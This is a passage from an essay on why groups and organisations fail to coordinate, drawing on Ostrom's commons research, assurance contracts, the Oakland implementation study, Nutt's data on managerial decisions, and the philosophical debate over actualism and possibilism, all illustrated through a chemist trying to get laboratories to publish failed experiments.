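The strongest objection to all this is that some groups have solved the problem. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest or irrigation system, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. Olson's argument suggests that the users will ruin the resource unless a government or an owner steps in, but Ostrom found many places where they had not ruined it even though neither had stepped in.

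The Swiss village of Törbel ruled in 1517 that no citizen could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Anyone could count a neighbour's cows, so cheating was hard, and the pasture survived. Ostrom also described fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing sites and then moved along the coast in turn, so that each boat got days at the best sites. A fisherman due at a good site had a strong reason to turn up, and he would see at once if somebody else was using it.

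In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
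5. Someone who breaks a rule pays a small penalty at first and a larger one for repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups handle local matters inside larger bodies.

Alanya's fishing rotation shows how such groups deal with the burden of enforcement, which was a problem for Olson's remedy. Each fisherman watches the site he is about to use because he wants to fish there, so monitoring takes him almost no extra effort. Olson had accepted that coercion or some special device could make a large group act in its common interest. Ostrom gave evidence that the users could create such a device themselves.

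Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues supported the case studies with experiments and field comparisons. In laboratory versions of the shared-resource problem, anonymous players who could not talk to each other took too much. Letting them talk reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, even though their promises were not binding. Standard game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference. Comparisons of irrigation systems in Nepal also challenged the assumption that governments manage resources better than the people who use them.

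The eight principles describe arrangements that lasted, and they don't show how likely a new one is to succeed. Ostrom's cases came from places where someone had already found an arrangement worth studying, although she included failures, which generally lacked several of the eight features. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported.

Groups like these also had advantages that many planners lack. The users depended heavily on the resource, expected to be there for years, and could see its condition. They often knew each other's reputations and had worked together before. The resource was not so damaged that restraint seemed pointless, nor so abundant that restraint was unnecessary.

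The ten laboratories do well on several of these points. They know who belongs to the field, they expect to stay in it, and they meet at conferences. But they have trouble monitoring each other. Anyone in Törbel could count cows, but nobody outside a laboratory can see a failed experiment that was never published. The medical editors' rule of 2004 addressed this problem because people could see when a registered trial had not reported its results. Most of Ostrom's other principles depend on monitoring, so a plan that copies them may fail if members cannot see what the others do.

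### Promises that wait for other promises

Groups without long-standing shared habits can use an assurance contract to act together. Each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. If too few sign, nobody has to do anything. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its goal.

Suppose the laboratories' contract takes effect only when all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, the tenth gains a net six days by signing. If any of them has refused, it loses nothing by signing. No laboratory can lose by signing, which removes the fear behind the stag hunt. But a single laboratory can block the arrangement by refusing, or just because its director is on leave.

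Requiring only eight signatures solves that but brings back some of Olson's problem. If seven others have signed, an eighth laboratory gains four days by signing. If eight others have signed, the contract will take effect anyway, so a laboratory saves three days of writing by staying out. The likely result is eight signatories and two free riders. Each signatory would still be four days ahead, so the chemist might reasonably accept this arrangement.

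The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a further variation in 1998, in which the organiser pays the signatories a bonus if the contract fails. A laboratory that expected the contract to fail would then have a reason to sign it, and if enough laboratories signed for that reason, the contract would succeed. The organiser needs money to put at risk and some confidence that the contract will succeed.

An assurance contract also needs some way to hold people to it afterwards. Kickstarter can charge backers because it already has their card details. The Free State Project, which wanted libertarians to gather in New Hampshire, asked people to promise to move there within five years once 20,000 had signed. It reached 20,000 signatures in 2016, but most signers had not moved when the five years ran out. They had signed for free, and nobody could make them take on the expense of moving.

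### When everyone knows that everyone knows

Even a group that needs no contract may fail to act because its members don't know enough about each other. Suppose each laboratory tells the chemist privately that it will file its failures if the others do. She now knows that all ten are willing, but each laboratory knows only about itself. If she then writes to each one separately to say that all are willing, none of them learns whether the others got the same message. A laboratory that suspects they didn't has reason to expect them to hold back, and so has reason to hold back too.

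She could avoid this by announcing it at a meeting where all ten are present. Everyone would then know that all ten are willing, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. Weber's successful groups had it because the newcomers saw the record and the whole group knew they had seen it.

A LessWrong post, *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, applies a similar idea to opinions that people hide. Most pupils in a school may dislike bullying but keep quiet because objecting looks uncool. The post suggests an anonymous poll, which could show them that they are a majority without exposing anyone. A poll takes little effort, and a planner can often run it alone. But it works only if the hidden agreement exists, and the planner has to publish the result even if it doesn't. If a chemist polls ten laboratories in her field and only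 two are willing, publishing the result makes it common knowledge that the other eight are not.

The same post advises people in a stag hunt to assure the others that the plan will work, even if they have to lie about how confident they are. That might get a group to act together once, but it would make every later assurance less credible, including the ones a planner needs when forecasting what the group will do. It would be safer for the chemist to find out privately who is willing, start with those two laboratories, and make her announcement when she has a record worth announcing.

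## Why organisations fail to carry out what they decide

Suppose the chemist's society votes for the register, every laboratory intends to use it, and the treasurer sets the money aside. If Wentworth is right about organisations of more than ten people, the register will probably still never open.

Testing that claim requires decisions made by someone with the authority to make them. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) defines implementation as starting only after a law has passed and officials have committed the funds. If a proposal fails before then, the cause is something other than implementation, often that too few people wanted it.

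### A hangar in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency that paid for public works in poor areas, announced it would spend about $23 million in Oakland, California. It expected the spending to create about 3,000 jobs, and it wanted many of them to go to the city's unemployed black residents. The largest projects were a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. The EDA would help the Port of Oakland build the hangar, the port would lease it to World Airways, and the airline would expand and hire minority workers.

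*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) reports that almost nothing had changed on the ground after several years, although the agency had the money and local officials seemed to favour the plan. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), a retrospective essay on the book, adds that there appeared to be hardly any conflict.

Building the hangar required the agreement of the port, the airline and the EDA's offices in Washington. Few of the unemployed had the skills for the planned jobs, so the project also needed a training programme, which brought in the Department of Labor. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, describes a special task force, made up mostly of young EDA staff, set up to hurry things along. The agency's Washington staff apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and Miernyk saw no evidence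 that it sped anything up.

Pressman and Wildavsky were not describing sabotage or corruption. They called the causes "prosaic and everyday". Participants had to reach a long series of agreements and then keep to them. The book lists seven reasons why people who support a goal may still hold up the work:

1. The project conflicts with something else they have promised to do.
2. They have nothing against it but prefer another programme.
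3. They are busy with other projects.
4. They depend on somebody who feels no urgency.
5. They disagree about who should be in charge.
6. They disagree about legal or procedural requirements.
7. They agree but lack the power or money to do their part.

Everyone in a group can want a goal without everyone wanting each step towards it. A port official, for instance, could sincerely want jobs for the unemployed and still spend a year arguing about who would pay if the hangar cost more than expected. The participants in Oakland shared a goal but did not agree on how much other business to give up for it. The case is therefore only a partial example of the failure Wentworth had in mind, in which every member wants the plan carried out.

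The case also has weaknesses as evidence. Nearly everything later writers say about it comes from this one book, and O'Toole complains that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards. Miernyk thought the EDA had picked a very difficult target. Prompt construction would not have given school dropouts the skills the new jobs required.

There is some doubt about whether the programme failed. After the *New York Times* reviewed the book favourably, Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the paper in protest. The port had told him that the marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the regular employment figures covered five counties. Unemployment across that area rose from 5.0% in 1965 to 5.7% in 1972, but this is weak evidence of what a single port did.

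Reading and the port both had reasons to give a high number. But if the true number was at least half as high, the programme that looked like a failure when Pressman and Wildavsky studied it looked like a late, partial success a few years later.

### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky also offered a general explanation of why such projects stall. They counted 30 points in the Oakland programme that required a decision. At many of these points several participants had to agree, so the programme needed 70 clearances in total, where a clearance is one participant's agreement that a project can go on.

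If each of the 70 clearances independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of getting all of them is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.06% |

A planner who is 95% sure of every participant would probably describe the project as nearly certain, yet it has only about a 3% chance of succeeding, because all of the participants have to come through. This is a good reason to be suspicious of plans in which every step looks easy.

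Many government programmes do work. The US government, for example, sends Social Security payments to tens of millions of people every month. If a calculation makes such ordinary success look almost impossible, the calculation is probably wrong. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen, 1982) argued that the mistake was to treat each clearance as a single, separate gamble, when a planner can ask again after a refusal. Suppose a plan needs 70 clearances and each request has a 90% chance of success. If the planner may ask only once for each clearance, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.06%. If the planner may make three independent attempts at each, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 0.999⁷⁰, about 93%.

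Bowen's other tactics are to package clearances, start a bandwagon and shrink the policy. Their effects are easy to illustrate with made-up numbers:

- **Packaging:** The planner combines the 70 questions into seven packages of ten. If each package has a 90% chance, all seven pass about 48% of the time.
- **Bandwagon:** The first ten participants each have a 90% chance of agreeing, but their agreement raises everyone else's chance to 99.9%. The whole project then has about a 33% chance.
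- **Shrinking the policy:** The planner drops the parts that need the most signatures, leaving 20 clearances at 95% each. The chance of success rises from about 3% to 36%.

The 93% figure depends heavily on why participants refuse. If an official said no because she was on leave or a form was missing, a second request may well succeed. If she said no because the project would take money from her own department, asking again won't change her answer. Suppose each clearance starts with a 10% chance of refusal, but half of that risk comes from people who will never agree. However often the planner asks, each clearance then has at most a 95% chance of being granted, and the whole project's chance of success falls back to about 3%. A planner therefore needs to know which kind of refusal she is likely to meet.

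Persistence also takes time. At a 90% chance per request, 70 clearances would need about 78 requests on average. If each took three weeks and the planner could make only one at a time, she would need about four and a half years. Even if every participant agreed at the first request, she would need four years. Asking ten participants at once would cut the wait to well under a year, if their decisions did not depend on each other. Long delay fits what we know of Oakland better than simple failure does, because much of what Miernyk describes there is delay.

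Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, criticised the argument more strongly. He concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis, that the supposed proof depended on its assumptions and calculations, and that the model fitted only one special case of how organisations carry out policy. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which the original model rules out.

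I would use the multiplication as a warning about overconfidence, not as a forecast. The figures of 90% and 95% were not based on records, and small errors in them greatly change the answer. Raising the chance of each clearance from 95% to 99%, a difference few planners could detect, raises the chance of success from 3% to 49%.

### What goes wrong inside one organisation

The Oakland participants belonged to separate bodies with separate budgets. A company can also fail to carry out its own decisions, for several reasons, even though having one board and one payroll should help.

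An organisation may fail to carry out a decision because its members want different things. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition whose members never fully settle their disagreements. Suppose a chemical supplier decides to deliver faster. The sales staff want plenty of stock, the finance department wants as little as possible, and the plant wants to make one product for weeks at a time. In spring customers complain, so the plant switches products more often. By autumn costs have risen, finance complains, and the plant goes back to long runs. Cyert and March called this sequential attention to goals. It avoids conflict because nobody has to say which goal matters more, but to an outsider the company would seem to have dropped its decision within a year.

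Sometimes the conflict is more deliberate. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes a firm that tried to make its departments use an information system that one of its subsidiaries had built and could not sell. The department managers refused to take part in a trial, so the chief executive offered extra money to any department that would run the new system beside its old one. The department chosen for the trial kept relying on the old system and fed the new one false information until it malfunctioned, then cited the malfunctions as proof of a bad design. The firm gave up. To its board, the firm might look unable to get anything done, but the department had succeeded in carrying out its own plan.

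Routines can block a decision that nobody opposes. Most staff spend most of the day following procedures, as the Air Force did when it answered Kennedy's advisers from its existing plans. If the chemists' society votes to accept failed experiments but nobody changes the submission form, authors will have nowhere to enter them. Changing the form may also be harder than it looks, because a routine often settles an old quarrel about who does what. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to truces for this reason. The editor may suspect, perhaps rightly, that a new box on the form means more work for her office.

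People may also lack information that a colleague would gladly share. Wentworth once thought this was the usual problem. His earlier essay, *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, gives the example of a car dealership whose sales staff don't know which cars the marketing staff are advertising. It also describes the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, when, by his account, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. An army officer who needed to reach the marines had to find a pay phone and go through a base in the United States. The people in these examples had no channel between them, did not know whom to ask, or used different terms and formats, but their goals did not conflict.

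A commenter doubted the word "usually", and thought that disagreement about goals and lack of trust often cause the information problems. Wentworth accepted that these matter, but replied that most real coordination problems would go away if the right two or three people spent a day talking. This is much more hopeful than his later remark about organisations of more than ten people. It also suggests that a planner acting alone can help by finding those people and introducing them. For example, the chemist might achieve more by having lunch with the person who maintains the submission form than by winning another vote.

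Even well-informed and willing staff may lack the time to carry out a decision. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who studied improvement programmes at manufacturers, described how urgent work crowds out the work that would reduce it. For example, a laboratory technician might work 40 hours a week, spending 10 on maintaining instruments and 30 on running samples. Each hour of maintenance she skipped would add two hours of repairs a week over the following month.

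| Month | Maintenance | Repairs | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 hours | 0 hours | 30 hours |
| 1: a deadline | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| 2: she stops maintenance to catch up | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4: she restores maintenance | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

In the first month her manager sees output rise and concludes that pressure works. By the third month output is a third below normal, and the obvious response is more pressure. To recover, she would have to run only 10 hours of samples a week for a month, and a manager who is already worried about output is unlikely to allow that. Repenning and Sterman called this a capability trap. They also found that managers in it tend to blame lazy or undisciplined workers, which makes the trap harder to see.

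Organisations are especially likely to fail to carry out a decision to improve something, because the work usually takes time now and the benefit comes later. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, uses the term policy resistance for the wider pattern in which a social system's response defeats a well-meant intervention.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Better information would fix the dealership's problem, but it would not have helped the firm whose department sabotaged the trial. Only the routines, the missing information and the lack of time are clear examples of organisational dysfunction, because in the other cases members want different things.

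### How often decisions fail

Nutt made the most direct attempt to count how often organisations carry out their decisions. Over about 20 years he collected 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, including companies, hospitals and government agencies. The decisions covered such things as new products, equipment, staffing and mergers. He interviewed the person responsible for each decision and checked the account with other people who knew about it. He followed each decision for two years and counted it as a success if the organisation put it to use.

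After two years, 62% of the decisions were still in use and 50% were in full use. The results differed a great deal with how managers had tried to put a decision into effect:

| How the manager implemented the decision | Decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Showed people why change was needed and how it would help | 26 | 92% |
| Involved those affected, usually through a task force | 63 | 73% |
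| Had experts argue for it | 133 | 47% |
| Issued an order | 132 | 35% |

Managers used the two least successful methods in about three-quarters of the cases. In about 20 cases, the manager brought everyone affected into the task force, and 95% of those decisions were in full use two years later. One firm, for example, asked all its accountants what they needed before it bought a financial analysis package.

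This evidence comes closest to testing Wentworth's premise, because it covers decisions in which the people affected took part. If organisations usually can't do what their members want, wide involvement should not have helped much. The pattern suggests instead that many of the other decisions failed because people resisted them.

One weakness of the comparison is that managers may involve everybody when a decision is small and popular, and give orders when they expect resistance. Nutt reported that the most successful method, in which the manager first showed why change was needed, worked regardless of the initial resistance, the decision's importance or the resources behind it. But he did not assign the methods at random, and only 26 decisions used the most successful one.

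Some decisions in the failed half came from organisations that were able to act on them. Nutt describes an air-conditioning manufacturer that agreed to develop a part for a solar heat pump, worked on it for eight years and never found a suitable material. The company eventually dropped the project, but its mistake was that it persisted too long with a poor decision. Other decisions were probably abandoned because somebody noticed that they were mistakes. The 50% figure therefore probably overstates how often organisations are unable to do what they have decided. However, an executive at each organisation suggested the decision to study, and executives may prefer to suggest ones that went well, which would lower the figure.

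Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull asked 7,600 managers in 262 companies across 30 industries how far they could rely on each other. 84% said they could rely on their boss and their direct reports always or most of the time, and roughly 59% said the same about colleagues in other units. Government Executive (2015) compares the 84% with a figure of only 9% for other units, but the 9% leaves out managers who answered "most of the time".

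That is still a large difference, and it fits the Oakland story, in which problems arose more between organisations than within them. But the survey measured managers' opinions, and people tend to judge their own teams more kindly. According to CFA Institute's *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (2015), a digest of the study, the researchers deliberately chose complex companies in volatile industries, so the results may not apply to a firm with one product in a stable industry.

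Business books often repeat the claim that 70% of programmes to change an organisation fail. Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), examined five published sources for this figure and found no valid and reliable evidence behind any of them. One well-known early version, from a 1993 book on redesigning companies, was an openly unscientific guess that 50% to 70% of such efforts fell short of the dramatic results they aimed for. That could include efforts that achieved smaller improvements.

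In *Factors contributing to organizational change success or failure* (2019), Jones, Firth and colleagues analysed 200 case studies of organisational change and found that most counted as successes. The case studies were reflective accounts, so they may flatter the people involved. Taken together, the studies don't establish a single failure rate, because each defines failure differently, but none reports a rate close to 100%.

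### Organisations that rarely fail

Some large organisations carry out difficult, dangerous work with very few mistakes. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers. A carrier at sea has about 5,000 people on board. Its crew may land jets about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, next to fuel and weapons. Many of the people on deck are barely out of school, and most will leave within a few years.

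The crews manage this partly by loosening the hierarchy. During flight operations, the person who knows most about a problem often directs the response, whatever their rank. The Navy allows and expects anyone on deck who sees a danger to stop a landing. Several people also watch the same step. If one checker misses one error in ten, three independent checkers together miss one in a thousand. Bowen's arithmetic of repeated attempts applies here too, with the repetition planned in advance.

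The Navy's system is expensive because it pays people to check what others have already checked, and crews train for months before they deploy and keep practising at sea. A company under pressure for quarterly results would be tempted to cut this checking and training, as the technician's manager cut maintenance. The system also fails sometimes. A fire on the USS *Forrestal* killed 134 people in 1967, and a crash on the USS *Nimitz* killed 14 in 1981.

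Carriers are a selected example too, because researchers studied them for their unusual reliability. They show what a large organisation can do, not what a typical one does. Their crews also practise the same task thousands of times and see immediately whether they got it right. A professional society opening its first register has no such practice and may take years to learn that nobody is using it.

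### Is it approximately 100%?

Nutt's successful decisions and the carrier crews show that Wentworth's figure does not describe organisations in general. On a more charitable reading, it may still hold for burdensome decisions outside an organisation's routines. Nutt's data partly test this, since 35 of his decisions were reorganisations, such as mergers and restructurings, which are far from routine for most companies, and he reported that results varied little between types of decision. But the managers in his study had authority over the staff who had to act, and usually had some reason of their own to want the result. He did not study companies that had agreed to give up profit for the public good, which is closer to what worried Wentworth, and the other studies here did not examine such decisions separately either. Their failure rate could be much higher than 50%.

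The failure rate also rises when a plan needs several organisations. If three organisations each have an even chance of carrying out a decision, and their failures are independent, all three will succeed one time in eight. The Oakland case and the survey of managers both suggest that work across a boundary between groups is less reliable than work within one group, though neither gives a probability that a planner could multiply in this way.

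Once the society has voted for the chemists' register and set aside the money, a reasonable first forecast is that the decision has about an even chance of being carried out. The chemist could raise that estimate if the staff who will run the register help to design it and have hours set aside for the work. She should lower it for every outside body that still has to agree, and sharply if any would lose something by agreeing.

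## Which actions a planner can count as options

A planner who gives the society an even chance of opening its register must still use that forecast correctly when she compares her own possible actions. Wentworth's mistaken planner fails to do this. Her mistake can be written as a rule, alongside the rule that should replace it.

Let *a* be an action the planner could take, *b* a combination of actions by everybody else, and V(*a*, *b*) the value of the result. The mistaken planner looks through all the combinations, finds the one with the highest V(*a*, *b*), and does her own part of it, *a*. The correct rule scores only her own actions:

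score of *a* = the sum, over every *b*, of P(*b* if *a*) × V(*a*, *b*)

P(*b* if *a*) is the chance that the others would do *b* if she did *a*. She then takes the action with the highest score. Other people's actions still matter a great deal to her choice, but each has a probability that may depend on what she does.

### Ten firms and one standard

Suppose a standard is worth 100 if ten firms all adopt it and nothing otherwise. A planner has time this year either to campaign for the standard or to finish another project that is worth 15 and depends on nobody else.

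One possible campaign would persuade the firms separately, raising each firm's chance of adopting the standard from 80% to 85%. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt rises from 0.8¹⁰, about 10.7%, to 0.85¹⁰, about 19.7%. The campaign adds about 9 percentage points, so the planner should finish the other project.

A different campaign would press for one rule that binds all ten firms, and would raise the chance of getting that rule from 40% to 60%. It adds 20, so it is a better use of her year than the other project. The scores under the correct rule are:

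| What the planner does | Firms decide separately | One rule binds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 19.7 | 60 |
| Finishes the other project | 10.7 + 15 = 25.7 | 40 + 15 = 55 |

The mistaken planner values both campaigns at 100 because she imagines herself campaigning and all ten firms adopting. She would choose either campaign over the other project, and she cannot tell the good campaign from the bad one.

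Taken literally, her rule wouldn't recommend a campaign. If she could choose for the firms, the best combination would have all ten adopt the standard while she finished the other project, for a total of 115. A planner who campaigns recognizes that the firms need persuading but assumes the campaign will persuade them.

Even the correct rule can pick the wrong project if the forecasts are inaccurate. If the first campaign raised each firm to 88% instead of 85%, it would add about 17 and beat the other project. Few planners could tell those two figures apart, and people often misjudge how much influence they have over others. The gain also depends on where the firms start. The same five-point rise adds about 25 if they start at 90%, but less than 0.2 if they start at 50%. So a campaign to win over separate firms is worth most when nearly all of them are already willing.

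### Options that only look available

The teacher and writer Duncan Sabien introduced the term "fabricated option", which Wentworth borrowed, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*. Such an option feels as real as the others, so people don't notice that it could not happen. In one of his examples, a child wants to give up piano lessons after three years. The parent sees a choice between making the child continue, after which everything will be fine, and letting the child's talent go to waste. But by making the child continue, the parent may lose much of the child's trust. The real choice is between lessons with that loss of trust and a good relationship without the lessons. Sabien grants that the lessons are sometimes worth the loss, and objects only to leaving it out of the decision.

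He distinguishes an available action with an unrealistic story attached from one that is entirely made up, but says the difference doesn't matter much because both make the realistic options look worse than they are. The difference does matter to a planner, because she can actually campaign. She may still choose to do so after replacing 100 with a realistic figure, as she should with the binding rule. But she can't make the ten firms adopt the standard, so she has to take that off her list.

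Sabien thinks people fabricate options to avoid facing an unpleasant choice. If so, group plans should be most tempting when everything the planner can do alone looks too small for the problem. His explanation is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than data. He also warns against treating the label "fabricated option" as a diagnosis. To call a plan a fabricated option, a critic needs a forecast of what the group will do, just as the planner does.

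Wentworth suggests that fabricated options arise from an efficient search method that mathematicians call relaxation. The planner drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and then works out how to meet the constraints she dropped. If she never does the last step, what she has is a fabricated option. Dropping a constraint does little harm if it is easy to satisfy later. A carpenter can design a table as if the timber were already in the living room, because getting it there takes one trip to a shop. Wentworth thinks coordination is usually much harder to arrange afterward.

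Assuming that everybody will cooperate is therefore a legitimate first step. It gives the planner an upper limit, since no campaign can add more than the standard is worth. If the standard were worth 12, she could drop it, because even a campaign certain to win over all ten firms would be worth less than the project worth 15. Since the standard is worth 100, she has reason to look for a campaign that works, and that search may lead her to the binding rule. The chemist can likewise begin by designing a register that all ten laboratories use, as long as she then asks what would make each of them use it.

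### The professor who would not write the review

People can make the same mistake about themselves. Someone who wants to be asleep by eleven may decide at 10:30 that there is time for one more twenty-minute game, and still be playing at two. They could have stopped after one game, but they were not going to. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether something a person could do, but would not do, should count as one of their options.

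The best-known case comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Goldman in 1978. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book that he understands better than anyone else. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, the second best is that he declines and the journal finds another reviewer, and the worst is that he accepts and writes nothing. He is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never do it. Should he accept?

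Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he could perform. Actualists say he should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting.

Possibilism can require an act that leads to disaster. If lives depended on the review, the professor would still have a duty to accept it, even though he wouldn't write it and people would die. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write. Actualism, by contrast, seems to excuse people for being unreliable. In one extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Under actualism, he should kill one person today.

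Jackson and Pargetter tried to defend both answers, that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a philosophy blog post, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the set of options to compare. If the question is whether to accept, the options are accepting and declining, and he ought to decline. If the question covers the whole month, the options also include accepting and then writing, and he ought to do that. He can't do both, but they deny that he must therefore fail in a duty whatever he does. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) explains why, using another passage from their paper. The duty to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write, so if he did accept and write, he wouldn't have had that duty. Critics object that a professor deciding whether to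 accept still wouldn't know which duty comes first.

Both sides usually assume that there is a fact about what the professor would do, but a planner seldom has such a fact, even about herself. A newer proposal, *Probabilism*, tries to settle the dispute with probabilities, which leave the future open. If a written review is worth 10, a substitute's review 6 and no review 0, the professor should accept only if he is more than 60% likely to write it.

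The planner's rule resembles actualism, since both judge an action by what would follow from it. But she can accept the rule without being an actualist. Possibilists say the professor should accept because writing the review is up to him, and the possibilist Michael Zimmerman says that what matters is what a person can control. The planner cannot control, today or later, whether ten firms adopt a standard, so possibilism gives her no reason to campaign as if she could.

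Goldman proposed a stricter test, under which a person is able today to do something next month only if wanting today to do it would lead to doing it next month. By this test, the professor is not able to complete the review. The planner is not able to bring about the firms' adoption either, however reliable she is.

A group, like the professor, may be able to do something that it would not actually do. Suppose the chemists' society could open a register and look after it, but would neglect it within a year. If the society declined, a university library would run a plainer register and keep it going. Possibilists think the society should open its register, while actualists think it should leave the job to the library. But on either view, the chemist who advises the board can recommend the library, because advising is her own action and possibilists agree that people should choose their advice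 by its results. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

The same reasoning applies to the chemist's opening speech. "We should publish our negative results" may be true of the chemists as a group, but it may still be a poor thing for her to say if nobody will act on it.

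### What a group's duty asks of one member

Lawford-Smith (2012) argues in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* that members of a group may have no duty to do their share of what the group ought to do if they expect the others not to do theirs. In one example, the four members of a furniture company drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child under it. All four must lift to free the child, so the company ought to lift the piano. But one of them, Kewa, predicts that the other three will panic and run. Lifting alone would achieve nothing, so Lawford-Smith concludes that he has no duty to do it. He should probably go and look for help.

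What a member should do depends on how the members' contributions combine. Lawford-Smith describes four cases:

| How contributions combine | What a member should do |
|---|---|
| Each one helps a little | Contribute, whatever the others do |
| The task needs everyone | Contribute, unless it is reasonable to believe that somebody won't |
| The task needs only some members | Contribute, unless it is reasonable to believe that enough others will |
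| The task needs only some members, and extra people get in the way | Contribute, unless it is reasonable to believe that enough others will and that one more would do harm |

Contributing includes trying to persuade the others. A planner's belief about whether the others will act also has to fit the evidence. If the other three are already bending down to the piano and waiting for Kewa, he can't excuse himself by refusing to believe that they will lift.

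The ten-firm standard needs all ten firms, but the chemists' register is closer to the first row, because each laboratory's report saves the others time even if no other laboratory writes one. A chemist who cares about the field as much as about her own laboratory can publish her failures now, without waiting for the others. That is an option for her, though it would achieve much less than changing the field.

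Lawford-Smith's rule depends on a belief that a member either has or lacks, so it is hard to apply when the evidence is mixed. A firm may think that each of the other nine is 95% likely to adopt the standard. The chance that at least one of them won't is then about 37%, and the rule doesn't specify whether that is enough to excuse the firm. Under the expected-value rule, the firm should adopt if 63% of the benefit is greater than the cost.

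Two people who both follow the expected-value rule can still end up with a bad result. *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) adapts a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which two industrialists each own a stock of a chemical. If both release it, they reverse global warming. If neither does, warming continues and kills millions. If only one does, the effect on the environment is far worse. Suppose each will refuse whatever the other does. Each then does the best she can by refusing, because releasing the chemical alone would be a catastrophe. Millions of people die even though neither has made a mistake about her own options.

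Dietz argues that something has still gone wrong, and that the pair, as a group, ought to have acted differently. He thinks groups can have reasons for action that are not just the sum of their members' reasons. But he also argues that a member has a reason to do her part only if the others will do theirs, and that a group's general reasons to do good never change what any one member ought to do. If he is right, the chemist's "we should" can be true without changing her own reasons. Others think each industrialist should start by asking what the pair should do, a method known as team reasoning.

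Even without team reasoning, the industrialists may have one more option. Dietz reports Derek Parfit's point that, in versions of the case where both would release the chemical if either suggested it, each acts wrongly by keeping quiet. One person can make the suggestion alone, and the correct rule would score it highly because the other is so likely to go along with it. The suggestion has no value if both are too stubborn to listen.

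### Whether one person can intend what two people do

People who tell a friend "we're having dinner on Friday" seem to be expressing an intention, not a prediction. This creates a puzzle for the advice to choose one's own actions and predict everyone else's. A person can intend only what she thinks is up to her, and whether two people have dinner is partly up to the other person. If she intends that they have dinner, she seems to be deciding for her friend, but if she doesn't, it is hard to see how the two of them ever decide to do anything together.

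The philosopher David Velleman proposed that each person has a conditional intention, such as "I intend that we have dinner together if you intend the same." On his view, when both people have such an intention, each meets the other's condition, and this settles what they will do. Roth (2014) replies in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* that it settles nothing. If my intention depends on yours and yours depends on mine, then mine depends on itself. I intend to have dinner if I intend to have dinner, which is consistent with both of us staying at home.

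An assurance contract like Kickstarter's avoids this objection, because signing is a separate act that each person can do alone. A planner who has only heard nine directors say "we're in if the others are" should not treat those remarks as signatures.

Another answer is to predict what the partner will do. I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I have good reason to expect sun, although I don't control the weather, so perhaps I can intend that we have dinner if I have good reason to expect you to come. Roth has two objections. In the first, I want a friend to join a protest with me but know that he would never get round to it. I arrange lunch and a film downtown with a gap between them so that we "come across" the protest, and he joins it, as I predicted. I got what I intended, but we were not protesting together, at least at the start, because I had used him.

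He also objects to the reasoning itself. To rely on your intention to have dinner, I must think that it is well founded, which it is only if I am going to come. I therefore have to predict my own intention before I can form it. But if I already know that I will intend to come, I have nothing left to decide.

The objection matters little to a planner who only wants a result. The chemist wants the failed experiments to become public, and she doesn't much mind whether the laboratories act together in a philosopher's sense. But the objection does raise a problem for two laboratories that each try to forecast the other's decision as an outside observer, because each would have to know its own decision before it could finish the forecast.

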